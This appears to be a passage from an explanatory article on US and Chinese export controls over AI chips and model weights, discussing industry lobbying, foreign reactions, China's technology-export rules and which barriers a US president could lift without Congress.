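Export controls most obviously reduce chip sellers' revenue, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has urged Washington to promote American AI abroad instead. OpenAI's Sam Altman has made the same case. AI companies' interests are more mixed. Anthropic supports controls on chips, which hold back its Chinese competitors, but it lost customers because of the control on models. Days before the June order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

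A strict control on weights would also bar many of the people who build and repair the models, because they are foreign, and Rozenshtein thinks it would make foreign talent much harder to recruit. Companies that have built Claude into their products would have to find out which of their employees are foreign and which of their programs send requests to a controlled model.

Foreign suppliers may gain from the order. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called it "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped Washington would not use this power. His company sells an alternative to American models, so he has a commercial interest in saying this. The European Commission said the episode showed Europe's need for technological sovereignty, and some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch".

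The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Unlike software, chips have serial numbers and are stored in warehouses. If that is right, controls on models mostly burden lawful customers and do not stop thieves or resellers.

Deliberate sharing lacks the lobby that chip sales have, because no American industry would profit from giving a rival government a frontier model on agreed terms, and the safety benefits would be spread across everyone. The businesses that lobby against export controls want to sell to China at a profit, which is different from wanting China to catch up.

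### China's own controls

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, has a counterpart to the deemed export rule: it covers controlled items that Chinese citizens or organizations provide to foreign ones, as well as goods that leave the country. A separate catalog lists technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license. In August 2020, while Trump was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added personalized recommendation technology to the catalog, which gave it a say over whether the sale could include TikTok's central algorithm.

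The Chinese government has also used these powers on newer AI companies. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with China's rules on exporting technology. A Chinese founder who moves abroad may therefore still be subject to Beijing's control over the technology.

Beijing also restricts travel by AI experts. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that they might reveal secrets or be arrested, as the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou was in Canada in 2018. Such limits would hurt a joint laboratory more than any rule on sharing files, because people carry know-how with them. They would also hinder the personal ties that Jeffrey Ding thinks complex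 safety cooperation requires.

This caution has not so far extended to finished models, and Chinese companies can publish their weights. China therefore guards its engineers and their methods more closely than the models they build. An American negotiator who asked to exchange American training methods for Chinese ones could meet as much resistance in Beijing as at home.

Xi Jinping publicly presents China as the country that shares AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea in November 2025, he promoted the global AI organization that Li Qiang had proposed in July, saying it could make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Chinese officials suggested Shanghai for its headquarters. In July 2026, Xi warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" and said that AI should not be "a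 solo performance by a single country". He has also proposed a shared cloud platform for the BRICS countries.

China's legislature would not vote Xi down, so he could probably relax China's rules faster than an American president could change American law. But outsiders have no roll-call votes or court cases to help them judge whether he would.

### What a president could do alone

An American president could remove more of the barriers than the politics suggest.

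| Barrier | Could a president lift it alone? |
|---|---|
| License requirements for models, or for Chinese researchers who work on them | Yes, since Commerce can grant licenses or withdraw the requirement |
| Limits on chip sales and rented computing power | Yes, by issuing a new rule |
| The ban on NASA and White House science office projects with China | Only project by project, with a certification to Congress |
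| The ban on exporting military equipment to China | Yes, but only after a formal report to Congress |
| Money for a joint laboratory | No, Congress has to provide it |
| A formal treaty | No, two-thirds of the Senate has to consent |

The ban on exporting military equipment to China dates from the sanctions that followed the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. It would matter if Washington classified a frontier model as a weapon. If the Commerce Department instead formally listed frontier models as emerging technology, the 2018 act would require a license to export them to countries under an American arms embargo, including China, but the administration would decide whether to issue it.

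The executive has recently changed export controls several times without a vote in Congress. After Trump and Xi reached a one-year truce in autumn 2025, the Commerce Department suspended a new rule that had extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. The suspension was set to run from November 10, 2025, to November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Commerce loosened the H200 rules two months after the truce and tightened other rules in November 2026.

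However, the weights belong to private companies, and a president who allowed Anthropic or OpenAI to give a model to China could not easily make them do it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government direct some private production for national defense, but using it to supply a rival state would invite a lawsuit that the company might well win. The government would probably also have to pay for what it took, and Congress would have to approve the money.

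A president could offer China a political agreement without the Senate, as Trump did with the dialogue, and license whatever the agreement required. The next president could cancel it just as easily. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but 34 senators could defeat it.
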